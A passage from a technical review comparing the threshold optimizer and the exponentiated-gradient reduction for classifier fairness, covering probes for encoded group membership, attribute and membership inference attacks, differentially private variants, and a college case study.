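$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\sigma(f(x_i))-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\sigma(f(x_i))\right)^{2}$$

Here f(x) is the network's raw output, σ turns it into a probability, and n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. Its strength λ ranged from 0 to 30.

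Lohaus and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to predict the sensitive attribute from the network's last layer, whose 2,048 values feed directly into the final score. They kept the network fixed while training the probe, and they excluded models that a strong penalty had made little better than a constant prediction.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, probe accuracy tended to rise with the strength of the constraint, λ. Lohaus and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if probe accuracy rises with every increase in λ and −1 if it falls with every increase. The correlation was above 0.49 and statistically significant in 62 pairs. The one negative correlation was far from significant (p = 0.64). When the networks predicted whether a person looks attractive and sex was the sensitive attribute, probe accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

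Two-dimensional maps of the last layer show the same pattern. Photographs of men and women are mixed together in an unconstrained smile classifier but form largely separate clusters in a constrained one.

The probe could already identify sex about nine times out of ten from the unconstrained attractiveness network, so the constraint strengthened an existing encoding rather than creating one. Lohaus and colleagues report plain rather than balanced accuracy, but that choice can't explain the upward trend because the group sizes are the same at every λ.

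The theory of group-blind cutoffs may explain part of the rise in probe accuracy, because estimating the sensitive attribute limits the network's loss of accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because probe accuracy also rose considerably in some pairs with "smiling" as the sensitive attribute, where the unconstrained network was already nearly fair and had little to correct.

The pattern also appeared in a much smaller network and on FairFace, a second dataset, which has 108,501 photographs. The correlation was less often significant when the penalty used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. Lohaus and colleagues also tested massaging, a pre-processing method that changes some negative training labels to positive in the disadvantaged group and some positive labels to negative in the advantaged group. It picks the people about whom an unconstrained classifier is least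 certain. Stronger intervention again made the group easier to read from the last layer, especially when the sensitive attribute was sex.

### A network that estimates the group on purpose

To find out whether a constrained network's decisions also depend on the group, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the sensitive attribute as a number close to 0 or 1. A weighted sum of the two gives the decision:

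$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2, \qquad \text{"yes" if } F(x) > 0$$

If g were always correct, this would apply a cutoff of −a₂ to f for group 0 and −(a₁ + a₂) for group 1. That is the group-specific cutoff rule that Lipton and colleagues proved to be the most accurate, except that the network predicts the group from the photograph. For sex, g was correct about 98% of the time.

Both heads are linear in the last layer's values z(x), so they merge into one:

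$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g)\cdot z(x) + (b_f + a_1 b_g + a_2)$$

The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one, so nobody could tell from its architecture that it adjusts its decisions based on its estimate of a person's sex.

The two-headed network also worked well as a fairness method. Lohaus and colleagues tried to cut the selection-rate gap between men and women by 80% on eight prediction tasks. The two-headed network succeeded on all eight, massaging on four, and the regularizer on one. When predicting attractiveness, the two-headed network was 77.0% accurate, compared with 77.2% for group-specific cutoffs that use each person's recorded sex.

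They then compared the two-headed network with the networks trained under the regularizer. By choosing a₁ and a₂ to imitate a constrained network, they reproduced its decisions about as closely as a second constrained network trained from a different random seed did. They also recovered the unconstrained network's decisions by subtracting a multiple of g and a constant from the constrained network's score, and the match was again about as close as retraining would give.

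So the constraint had changed the network in much the same way as an adjustment for estimated sex, and anyone with a separate group classifier could undo it. This resembles Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing, but with an estimated group instead of a recorded one. However, the smaller network's recovered attractiveness decisions were slightly worse than retraining would give, and some ResNet50 reconstructions also fell short of retraining when predicting who looks young.

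Lohaus and colleagues used the two-headed form to run a counterfactual test. For every person in the test set, they replaced g(x) with the median value for the other group, left f(x) alone, and checked whether the decision changed. For example, if a₁ = −2 and a₂ = 1, then F is f + 1 for someone the network classifies as group 0 and f − 1 for someone it classifies as group 1. Anyone with f between −1 and 1 would therefore get a "yes" as a member of group 0 and a "no" as a member of group 1.

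For the fairest attractiveness models, the test changed up to 30% of decisions under the regularizer and up to 35% under massaging. Retraining with a different random seed changed only about 7%. The test's changes all went from "no" to "yes" in one group and from "yes" to "no" in the other. On the smiling task, the regularizer had only narrowed the selection-rate gap from 15 to 10 points. The test changed only slightly more decisions there than retraining did, so it didn't settle whether that model treated the groups differently.

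Lohaus and colleagues present these results as evidence of disparate treatment under US law. The results have two weaknesses as evidence about how the networks work. The test changes a number in a reconstruction of the constrained network, not in the network itself. It also changes only the estimated sex, so it doesn't show what would have happened to a real person of the other sex. The test can't establish that any particular person lost out, because retraining alone reverses some decisions. Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets.

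These experiments did not test the exponentiated-gradient reduction, so they don't show how much a deep network trained with it would encode about the group. One might expect similar results, because the reduction penalizes gaps between groups during training, like the regularizer, and at large multipliers it changes training labels, as massaging does. But it returns several classifiers, each with its own internal values, and picks one at random for each prediction, so there is no single last layer to probe. Agarwal and colleagues also ran it with logistic regression and boosted trees, which have no hidden layers.

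The threshold optimizer needs no such experiment, because it leaves the base model's internal values unchanged.

### Attacks on the reduction's decisions

Aalmoes and colleagues tested the reduction itself, but only by trying to infer race and sex from the model's outputs. They used four datasets: 30,940 census records, 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, 15,830 patients from a medical survey (MEPS) and 8,212 photographs of faces (LFW). The models predicted high income, reoffending, heavy use of medical services and age over 35, respectively. All were neural networks with four small hidden layers, and none received race or sex as a feature.

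Earlier attribute inference attacks did badly when one group was much larger than the other, because guessing the larger group for almost everyone looked like the best strategy. On the census data, they identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Aalmoes and colleagues corrected for the imbalance and found that every unconstrained model leaked group membership.

| Dataset | Race, from the decision | Sex, from the decision | Race, from the score | Sex, from the score |
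|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 56% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| COMPAS | 62% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| Medical survey | 53% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Photographs | 61% | 78% | 61% | 79% |

Most of the leaks are modest in balanced accuracy, the measure used here. Sex is much easier to infer from the photograph model, even though that model only predicts age.

When Aalmoes and colleagues trained the models with the reduction under demographic parity, the accuracy of the attacks on decisions fell to about 50% on all four datasets. The measured accuracy matched the theoretical bound set by the gap in selection rates, except where it dipped slightly below 50%. That can happen when almost no gap remains, because the attacker picks the guessing strategy that works best on one sample, and the opposite strategy may happen to work better on the next.

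The reduction also kept the attack from succeeding when the attacker's records came from a somewhat different population. In another experiment, the model was trained on Alabama census data while the attacker had records from a different state, and the protection held across the other states.

The models' accuracy fell by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical survey. The census figure is surprisingly large, because in AIF360's worked example on census income data, the exponentiated-gradient reduction lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points under equalized odds. The two examples use different fairness criteria and learning algorithms, so part of the 15% may come from this experiment's set-up.

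For equalized odds, Aalmoes and colleagues proved that some leakage remains when base rates differ, but they did not measure an attack. One of the two base-rate gaps in their census data is 20 points. By a rough calculation, if a model's true positive rate were 60 points above its false positive rate, that gap would let an attacker infer group membership with a balanced accuracy of 56%, about what they measured for the unconstrained census models. For a person who wants to keep their group private, the choice of fairness criterion may therefore matter more than the decision to impose one.

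The tests do not cover observers who submit the same case repeatedly or attackers who know which fairness method the developer used. Other researchers have studied how an attacker who knows the method could use the fairness constraint to correct their guesses.

### An earlier audit with irregular results

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), reached a less reassuring conclusion. It audited the reduction and adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that trains a classifier against a second model that predicts the group from the classifier's predictions. The audit used five datasets and varied the minority group's share of the data. Attack success changed considerably with that share under both fairness methods, with no consistent trend across datasets. The paper reports these results only as curves and leaves the cause to future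 work.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. *DIKAIOS* describes the reduction with the equalized-odds constraint, and theory predicts that some information about the group remains under that constraint. Its fairness check also required only a ratio of at least 80% between the groups. The later experiments imposed demographic parity and brought the selection-rate gap close to zero.

*DIKAIOS* also audits models from the developer's point of view and looks for the worst case, in which the model receives the sensitive attribute as a feature. Even without a fairness method, adding the attribute raised the balanced accuracy of one attack on race from 60% to 68% on the census data and from 62% to 73% on COMPAS. A developer who uses the reduction can avoid that part of the risk by leaving the attribute out, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

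None of this explains the irregular curves in detail. A small minority group makes both the constraint and the attack harder to estimate, so some of the variation could be noise. Until someone separates noise from real effects, a near-chance result at one group proportion is weak evidence about the result at another.

### Comparing a fair model with its predecessor

Organizations often add a fairness constraint to a model that is already in use. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) examines what an observer can learn from seeing the model before and after the change. The experiments used small neural networks and three collections of face photographs. One group outnumbered the other nine to one in the training data, and the groups were balanced in the test data. The fair models were trained mainly with fair mixup, an in-processing method that differs from the exponentiated-gradient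 reduction and trains on blends of examples from the two groups.

The table shows how often an attacker correctly guessed the sensitive attribute, first from the model's scores and then from its internal values.

| Photographs and sensitive attribute | Scores: original | Scores: fair | Scores: both | Internal: original | Internal: fair | Internal: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
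| CelebA, heavy makeup | 57.1% | 51.1% | 69.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| CelebA, wavy hair | 54.2% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| UTKFace, gender | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| UTKFace, race | 56.9% | 52.0% | 64.3% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 73.8% |
| FairFace, gender | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| FairFace, race | 61.0% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 77.4% |

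Taken alone, every fair model's scores revealed less about group membership than the original model's did. The 47.5% for CelebA is below chance, but an attacker who reversed every guess would still be right only 52.5% of the time. When the attacker used the internal values, accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 points.

An attacker with access to both versions of the model did better than with either one alone in all seven cases. For gender on CelebA, the attack using the scores was 75.2% accurate, almost 19 points higher than with the original model. Larger networks gave similar figures for the same task (74.9% and 72.2%). Accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% when the training data ranged from moderately to very skewed. The advantage grew as the difference in fairness between the two versions increased. The study also reports the same trend for data sampling, reweighting, adversarial training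 and constraint-based training.

Lohaus and colleagues' decomposition suggests why comparing the constrained and unconstrained scores is so informative. If a constrained network's score is roughly the unconstrained score plus a₁g(x) + a₂, then the difference between the two scores estimates the group, even though the constraint hides the group in each constrained score.

The threshold optimizer has the same problem. In the lending example with the yes-or-no model, the original model approved 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so an observer could guess the group from a decision with a balanced accuracy of 55%. After the adjustment, both rates are 40%, and an observer can't infer the group from the new decision alone. But the adjustment changed 250 decisions in group 0 and none in group 1, so anyone whose decision changed must belong to group 0. An observer who has both decisions can guess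 the group with a balanced accuracy of 58.3%.

These attacks require access to two versions of the model. An observer could record a service's predictions before and after an update, or use an old version that remains available. The simplest defence is to publish results only from the fair model, but this is not always possible because organizations may have to keep earlier versions for audits, and customers can remember earlier decisions. Publishing decisions without scores, or rounding the scores, gives an observer less to compare but makes the model less useful to people who rely on its confidence.

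### Why internal values and outputs can disagree

In the privacy study, an attacker who saw the fair CelebA model's scores identified gender no better than chance, while one who saw the same model's internal values identified it 82.9% of the time. Both results can be right because the last step of the computation can remove information that every earlier step contains.

Lohaus and colleagues' two heads show how. Suppose f(x) equals u + 1 for people in group 1 and u − 1 for people in group 0, where u has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose also that g identifies the group perfectly. The network can then output

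$$F(x) = f(x) - 2g(x) + 1 = u$$

The final score has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't be used to infer membership. The last layer contains both f and g, and a probe can read the group from it with 100% accuracy. In this construction, the network removes the group difference from its output by using an estimate of the group, so the less the output differs between groups, the more easily a probe can read the group from inside the network.

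A network can also become fairer without encoding group membership more strongly. The internal values of the fair models revealed slightly less about the group in the privacy study, but more in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in both method and task. Fair mixup is one of a family of techniques meant to make the internal features neutral, while the regularizer penalizes only the predictions. In the privacy study, all seven fair models were more accurate than the originals on balanced test data. Fairness and accuracy did not conflict there, so separate cutoffs for each estimated group would have helped little. On the attractiveness task, accuracy fell as the constraint tightened, and using an estimate of sex limited the loss.

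Which result matters depends on how much of the model a person can see. A rejected applicant normally sees only a decision, while the developer, a vendor or anyone who downloads the model can examine its internal values.

### How the two methods compare on explanations

One study does evaluate the threshold optimizer and the reduction side by side on something other than accuracy and fairness gaps. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation for a prediction depends on which group serves as the point of comparison. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that divides a prediction among the features. Starting from a reference person b, it moves in a straight line to the actual person x and adds up each feature's effect on the score f along the way:

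$$\text{IG}_j(x;b) = (x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(b). The study computes them twice for each person, once per group, using the average of the group's members who share that person's true outcome as the reference b. It then scales both sets of contributions to the same length and measures the distance between them. A distance of zero means the explanation is the same whichever group provides the reference.

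The table gives averages over five splits of each dataset. The threshold optimizer and the reduction were both used to target equalized odds. The last column gives results for the study's own method, which penalizes this disparity during training.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Threshold optimizer | Reduction | Penalty on explanation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.066 |
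| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.034 |
| Adult income | 0.191 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.057 |

The threshold optimizer and the reduction never differ by more than 0.005, which is small next to the variation between splits. Neither reduces the disparity consistently. Both increased it on the Adult data and lowered it on the bank data, where their predictions got much worse. The F1 score on the bank data fell from 0.54 without a constraint to 0.25 with the threshold optimizer and 0.45 with the reduction.

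Across all 140 trained models, the equalized-odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in explanation disparity. On the Adult data, the reduction cut the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates from 14.2 to 6.1 points, while it was 17.5 with the threshold optimizer. Yet the explanations under the two methods depended almost equally on the reference group.

This does not mean that the two methods reveal equally much about group membership. In a linear model with weights w, the contribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ). Before scaling, the two explanations therefore differ by wⱼ times the difference between the groups' averages on that feature. A model that uses only income and payment history can show a disparity just because the groups differ on those features. Conversely, a network could have a low disparity and still contain an unused unit that identifies the group perfectly.

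The threshold optimizer doesn't alter the base model's score, so with the same base model its explanations should match the unconstrained ones exactly. On the Adult data they clearly differ (0.248 against 0.191). The study tuned each method separately, so the base models may have differed. It is also unclear how the study computed gradients for the threshold optimizer's cutoffs or the reduction's random choice among classifiers, since neither produces a smooth score of its own.

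None of these studies compared probes trained on models from each method. A comparison would need new experiments only for the reduction. These would involve training neural networks at several constraint strengths, without the sensitive attribute as a feature, and training a separate probe on each network in the final randomized classifier.

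## Experiments on leakage of training records, and private versions

Both fairness methods need the sensitive attributes of the people in the training data, even if the finished model doesn't use them. Those people face a different risk from the people the model judges, because an attacker may be able to work out from the model who was in the data, which group they belonged to, or how large each group was.

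### How a fairness constraint narrows the possibilities

Suppose an attacker knows everything about ten training records except the sensitive attribute, and also knows that the model approved five of these people and refused the other five. With two groups, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the missing attribute. If the attacker learns that the model satisfies demographic parity exactly on these records, each group must contain as many approvals as refusals. Only 250 of the 1,024 possibilities meet this condition and have at least one person in each group.

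This removes about 2 of the 10 bits of uncertainty. With 1,000 records, the constraint rules out 97% of the possibilities but removes only about 5 of the 1,000 bits, so an attacker learns almost nothing from it alone. It becomes useful when the attacker already has a guess that is systematically wrong.

Suppose the 1,000 people are 500 men and 500 women, and the model approves 200 of each. The attacker guesses sex from the other features and labels 260 of the approved people and 240 of the refused people as men. If these labels were right, the model would have approved 52% of men and 28% of women, which contradicts demographic parity. The smallest correction is to relabel 100 of the approved "men" as women, which makes both rates 40%. If 70 of these changes are right and 30 are wrong, the attacker gains 40 correct labels, or 4 percentage points of accuracy.

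### Reconstructing the sensitive attributes of training records

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, turned this idea into an attack and tested it on Fairlearn's versions of both the threshold optimizer and the reduction. The attacker knows the features and true outcomes of all training records, and has other records from the same population that include the sensitive attribute. The attacker trains a random forest on the other records to guess the sensitive attribute in the training records, then changes the least confident guesses until they fit the fairness constraint. Trying every possible combination of guesses would take exponential time, but for group fairness constraints the solver only needs to count four kinds of change (from either group to the other, among people with a "yes" or a "no"), and it took less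 than a second on average.

The table shows how many training records the attacker labelled correctly before and after the correction, when the target was the threshold optimizer. The attacker here also knew the model's decisions when making the first guess. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
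| Adult, sex | 81.4% → 85.8% | 80.7% → 84.0% | 80.5% → 80.7% |
| Texas public health insurance, youngest quarter or older | 86.0% → 87.5% | 86.0% → 86.1% | 85.9% → 86.1% |
| Texas income, white or not | 71.5% → 76.4% | 68.8% → 73.5% | 68.5% → 68.9% |

Equal opportunity helps the attacker least because it applies only to people with a positive outcome, who were a minority in these datasets. The results for the reduction were similar, with gains of up to 6 points. Ferry and colleagues varied the reduction's allowed gap from 0 to 20 points and found that stricter constraints helped the attacker more.

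Keeping the constraint secret did not help much. The attacker can measure the model's fairness gaps on the other records and assume that the developer constrained the smallest one. For the threshold optimizer under demographic parity, this identified the right criterion in 80% to 100% of runs, and the corrected guesses were at most one point less accurate than when the attacker knew the true constraint.

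Most of the attacker's success comes from ordinary correlations in the population. On the Adult data, an attacker who knew nothing about the model was already right 80.8% of the time. The correction also doesn't strictly require a fair model, because any published rate for each group on the training data, even an unfair one, would restrict the possible columns in the same way.

The attack is harder to carry out against the threshold optimizer than the results suggest. Ferry and colleagues assume that the finished model doesn't use the sensitive attribute, but the threshold optimizer does. An attacker who doesn't know someone's group can't reproduce that person's decision by querying the model, so they would need a record of the original decisions.

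### Telling whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer used it for training. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset was a defendant or a patient. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

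Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that fairness constraints can make membership inference easier. This could happen with the reduction because it adjusts the training weights of small groups the most, which may make the model depend heavily on a few of their records.

Later results are more mixed. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, describe earlier evaluations, including Chang and Shokri's, as limited to specific fairness methods. Their own experiments covered the reduction, three pre-processing methods and calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that tries to equalize error rates while keeping scores calibrated. They did not test the threshold optimizer. The target models were decision trees, random forests and neural networks, trained on six real datasets and a synthetic one.

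They measured the attacks separately for four subgroups in each dataset, defined by sensitive attribute and true outcome. Their strongest attack trains many copies of the model, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's. Risk is the attacker's balanced accuracy in distinguishing records that were in the training data from records that were not.

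The reduction generally lowered the risk more than any pre-processing method with random forests, but it did poorly with decision trees and neural networks. Calibrated equalized odds brought the risk close to 50%, but caused large and unpredictable losses of accuracy in some subgroups. Whether a fairness method helps or harms privacy therefore depends on the model.

Subgroup size had a more consistent effect, with small subgroups at greater risk under every attack and fairness method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which removing one person's record from a group of n people changes the model's output for that person by an amount proportional to 1/n. Removing a record from a group of 50 therefore changes the output 100 times as much as removing one from a group of 5,000.

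The threshold optimizer probably has little effect on leakage, because its cutoffs come from statistics about whole groups and so add little information about any one record. However, anyone who can see the base model's scores can still attack them as before.

### Inferring the make-up of a training set

An attacker may also want to know about the dataset as a whole, such as whether a hospital trained its model mostly on men. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, argues that equalized odds makes this harder. Let D₀ and D₁ be two populations that the training data might have come from. If both have the same base rate, then

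$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid D_1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid D_0)\big|\le \Delta_{EO}\sum_y P(Y=y)\,\big|P(A=1\mid Y=y,D_1)-P(A=1\mid Y=y,D_0)\big|$$

where Δ_EO is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Among people with the same outcome, the selection rate depends on the mix of groups only to the extent that the model treats the groups differently. If women make up 50% of one population and 20% of the other at each outcome, and Δ_EO is 10 points, the selection rates can differ by at most 3 points.

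The proof doesn't depend on how the developer achieved equalized odds, so it also covers the threshold optimizer and the reduction. But it only compares one model's selection rates on two populations, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use other signals, such as scores or the model's internal values.

Naidu trained a model on one group only, then continued training it on the other group with a penalty for violating equalized odds, while replaying some of the original data. The attacker compares the model's accuracy on the two groups and guesses that it was trained on the group where it does better. Naidu did not test the threshold optimizer or the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

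| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after |
|---|---|---|
| California income, sex | 14.3 points | 2.5 points |
| California income, race | 15.3 points | 3.7 points |
| COMPAS, race | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| German credit, sex | 14.0 points | 6.0 points |
| UTKFace photographs, race | 7.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Biographies, sex | 5.2 points | 0.9 points |

The second model in this comparison was trained on data from both groups as well as with the fairness penalty, so some of the improvement could come from the additional data alone. Naidu also treats any gap below 10 points as undetectable, which favours the defence, because an attacker with 10,000 test records from each group could reliably measure a gap of 2.5 points.

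### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. A randomized algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and considers two versions of your record equally likely. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure which version is right if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is above 99.99%, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. A common variant adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.

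In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues built private versions of both fairness methods. They considered a company that holds customer data without race and a regulator that holds the race data. Earlier proposals let the two train a model together under encryption, but encryption protects the data only during training. A support vector machine, for example, consists partly of training records, so the finished model could reveal those people's race.

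Their main guarantee covers only the sensitive attribute, so D and D′ differ in one person's group. It doesn't stop the company from inferring race from postcodes, because that correlation would exist whether or not any one customer had disclosed their race.

Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't prevent their correction step, because the step relies on a fact about whole groups. They didn't test this argument. They also note that announcing exact compliance with a fairness constraint isn't differentially private, because changing one person's group could make the announcement false.

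### A private threshold optimizer

Jagielski and colleagues start from the yes-or-no form of the threshold optimizer. The developer trains the base model without the sensitive attribute, so with two groups only eight numbers depend on that attribute: the shares of people with each combination of decision, group and outcome. Changing one person's group lowers one share by 1/m and raises another by 1/m, where m is the number of records. The algorithm adds Laplace noise with scale 2/(mε) to each share, then solves the usual linear program with slightly looser fairness limits.

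At ε = 1, this noise changes each count by two people on average. The guarantee allows for much worse luck. With probability at least 1 − β, the error rate rises by no more than

$$\frac{24\,|A|\ln(4|A|/\beta)}{m\varepsilon}$$

compared with the non-private threshold optimizer, where |A| is the number of groups. For two groups, 10,000 records, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 2.4 percentage points. The fairness guarantee depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome. If it contains 500 people, the gap can exceed the chosen limit by up to 8.5 points, and if it contains 100, by up to 51.

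The method is simple, but its rule still needs each applicant's group to make a decision. If only a regulator holds the race data, the company would have to involve the regulator every time. The privacy guarantee also covers only people in the fitting data, so a decision about a new applicant can still reveal their group.

### A private reduction

The reduction is harder to make private because it uses the sensitive attribute in every round, first to set the training costs and then to measure the fairness gaps. Jagielski and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary learning algorithm with a noisy, private one and add Laplace noise to the measured gaps before updating the Lagrange multipliers.

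Each round reveals a little more about the data, so more rounds require more noise in each. In their algorithm, the noise on a measured gap has scale

$$\frac{8\,|A|\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{(n_{\min}-1)\,\varepsilon}$$

where T is the number of rounds and n_min is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome. With two groups, 50 rounds, n_min = 500, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the average noise is about 91 percentage points, which would drown out almost any real gap. Averaging over more rounds doesn't help, because the noise in each round grows just as fast as averaging reduces it. The algorithm therefore runs for fewer rounds on smaller datasets.

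As in the original reduction, a higher cap on the multipliers tightens the fairness guarantee. In the original algorithm, a developer could compensate for a higher cap with more computing time, but in the private version, doubling the cap also doubles the bound on the accuracy loss.

More data helps the private reduction less than the private threshold optimizer. With a hundred times as many records, the bound on how much privacy protection worsens the classifier shrinks by a factor of about 100 for the threshold optimizer, but only about 10 for the reduction. However, the reduction's bound is relative to the best fair classifier, while the threshold optimizer's is relative to its own non-private version, which may be far from the best.

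The private reduction doesn't need the group at prediction time, but its guarantee improves if the classifier can use it. For equal false positive rates, Jagielski and colleagues prove that the cap can stay small in that case. They also give an example in which changing one person's group can shift the lowest achievable error rate by about 1/(γm) if the classifier can't use the group, but only by about 1/m if it can, where γ is the allowed fairness gap. With an allowed gap of one percentage point, hiding the shift could take roughly 100 times as much noise when the classifier can't use the group.

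Jagielski and colleagues tried both methods on about 2,000 records of US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The private threshold optimizer gave good trade-offs at meaningful values of ε, but the private reduction did not. They estimate that the reduction would need about ten times as much data.

Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, later gave a private algorithm for a broader class of problems. It needs less data than an earlier private method for approximate equalized odds, and in some cases exponentially less.

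### What the noise does to subgroups

Suleymanov and colleagues also combined the fairness methods with private learning algorithms. This brought membership inference close to random guessing for most subgroups, but often made the model nearly useless for some subgroups. On COMPAS, making the random forests trained with the reduction private lowered accuracy by 54 and 43 points, to below 5%, for the two subgroups with a favourable true outcome. Accuracy rose by 25 and 21 points for the two with an unfavourable outcome.

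A model that predicts the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone would produce this pattern. Such a model reveals little about its training data and treats the groups almost equally, so it would look good on both privacy and fairness. Suleymanov and colleagues likewise warn that fairness gaps often narrowed under differential privacy because accuracy fell.

The reported ε may also overstate the protection in the tests with the reduction. Suleymanov and colleagues describe using a private learner, but they do not mention adding noise to the measured gaps or dividing ε among the rounds, both of which Jagielski and colleagues do. Without those steps, the full procedure has a weaker guarantee than a single training run.

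### Fairness methods on private synthetic data

A developer can avoid redesigning each fairness method by making the data private first. A synthesizer measures statistics of the real records, adds noise, and generates artificial records that match the noisy statistics. Anything computed only from the artificial records has the same privacy guarantee as those records, however many rounds of training it takes.

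*Where to Intervene?* tests eight fairness methods on such data. The in-processing methods include the reduction and its grid-search version. The post-processing methods include AIF360's equalized-odds adjustment, which is the yes-or-no form of the threshold optimizer. The main experiments use four datasets, three kinds of classifier, and values of ε from 0.05 to 20, with 20 random seeds.

Adding a fairness method when training on synthetic data reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 11.9 percentage points and the gap in selection rates by 8.8 points, on average across all the methods. However, the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points.

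To compare stages, the study combines a model's predictive performance U (accuracy or F1 score) and fairness gap g into a distance from a perfect result:

$$S=\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-U)^2+\tfrac12 g^2}$$

It compares the better of two post-processing methods, the equalized-odds adjustment and reject option classification, with the best method from each of the other stages. Reject option classification changes predictions near the cutoff to favour the disadvantaged group.

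| Comparison | Average difference in distance | Share of comparisons post-processing won |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing against in-processing | −0.029 | 79.2% |
| Post-processing against pre-processing | −0.020 | 72.8% |

The reduction consistently narrowed the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates, and kept accuracy close to that of the unconstrained model on the same synthetic data. It still narrowed the gaps less than post-processing did, even after the study tried 25 combinations of settings. Grid search was often no better than using no fairness method.

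One possible reason is that post-processing learns only a few numbers, while the reduction must learn a whole classifier from distorted records. Access to group membership may also contribute, since the equalized-odds adjustment uses it for every prediction and AIF360's reduction does not by default.

In the main experiments, the post-processing methods also had a data advantage because the study fitted them to real records that the synthesizer had never seen. The privacy guarantee therefore did not cover the people in those records. Refitting these methods to private synthetic records left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged, although the noise had more effect when ε was below 1.

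## Institutional case studies and the law on using group membership

An organization's choice between the two methods depends on its contracts, its records and the law as well as on accuracy. Four applied studies from 2026 illustrate these constraints. None of them deployed a fairness method, and only one used an institution's own records.

### A college that can't retrain its model

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a public college in Ontario, Canada, that uses a vendor's platform to predict which new students will finish their programs. Advisors contact students the model flags as unlikely to finish. The platform selects the algorithm and prepares the data automatically. The college's data staff can do little to improve the model except add features, so they cannot use the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

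McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the vendor's model either, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records and adjusted its predictions with six post-processing methods. The data covered 168,550 first-semester students, including 42,138 in the test set. The experiment affected no actual students, and the researchers could not check whether the replica's predictions match the vendor's.

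A positive prediction here means that a student is expected to finish, so a false positive is a struggling student who does not appear on an advisor's list. The replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students.

Two of the six methods widened this gap. Both are meant to favour a disadvantaged group, but the researchers' code treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, so the methods favoured international students. Reject option classification, which changes predictions near the cutoff, widened the gap from 16 to 21 points. When McConvey and colleagues instead treated the group with fewer positive predictions as disadvantaged, the same method narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students whom the model missed rose from 44% to 50%.

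Of the six methods, the one most similar to the threshold optimizer gives each group its own cutoff so that about half of its members get a "yes". This made the rates nearly equal, but the model then correctly identified only 50% of successful international students, down from 98%. It also flagged about half of all students, so with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have to contact 100 people at the start of term.

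The 50% target caused this overload, not the use of group cutoffs. The replica predicts success for 82% of all students. Setting each group's cutoff to match that rate would flag 18% of each group, which is within the 8% to 25% that McConvey and colleagues consider realistic.

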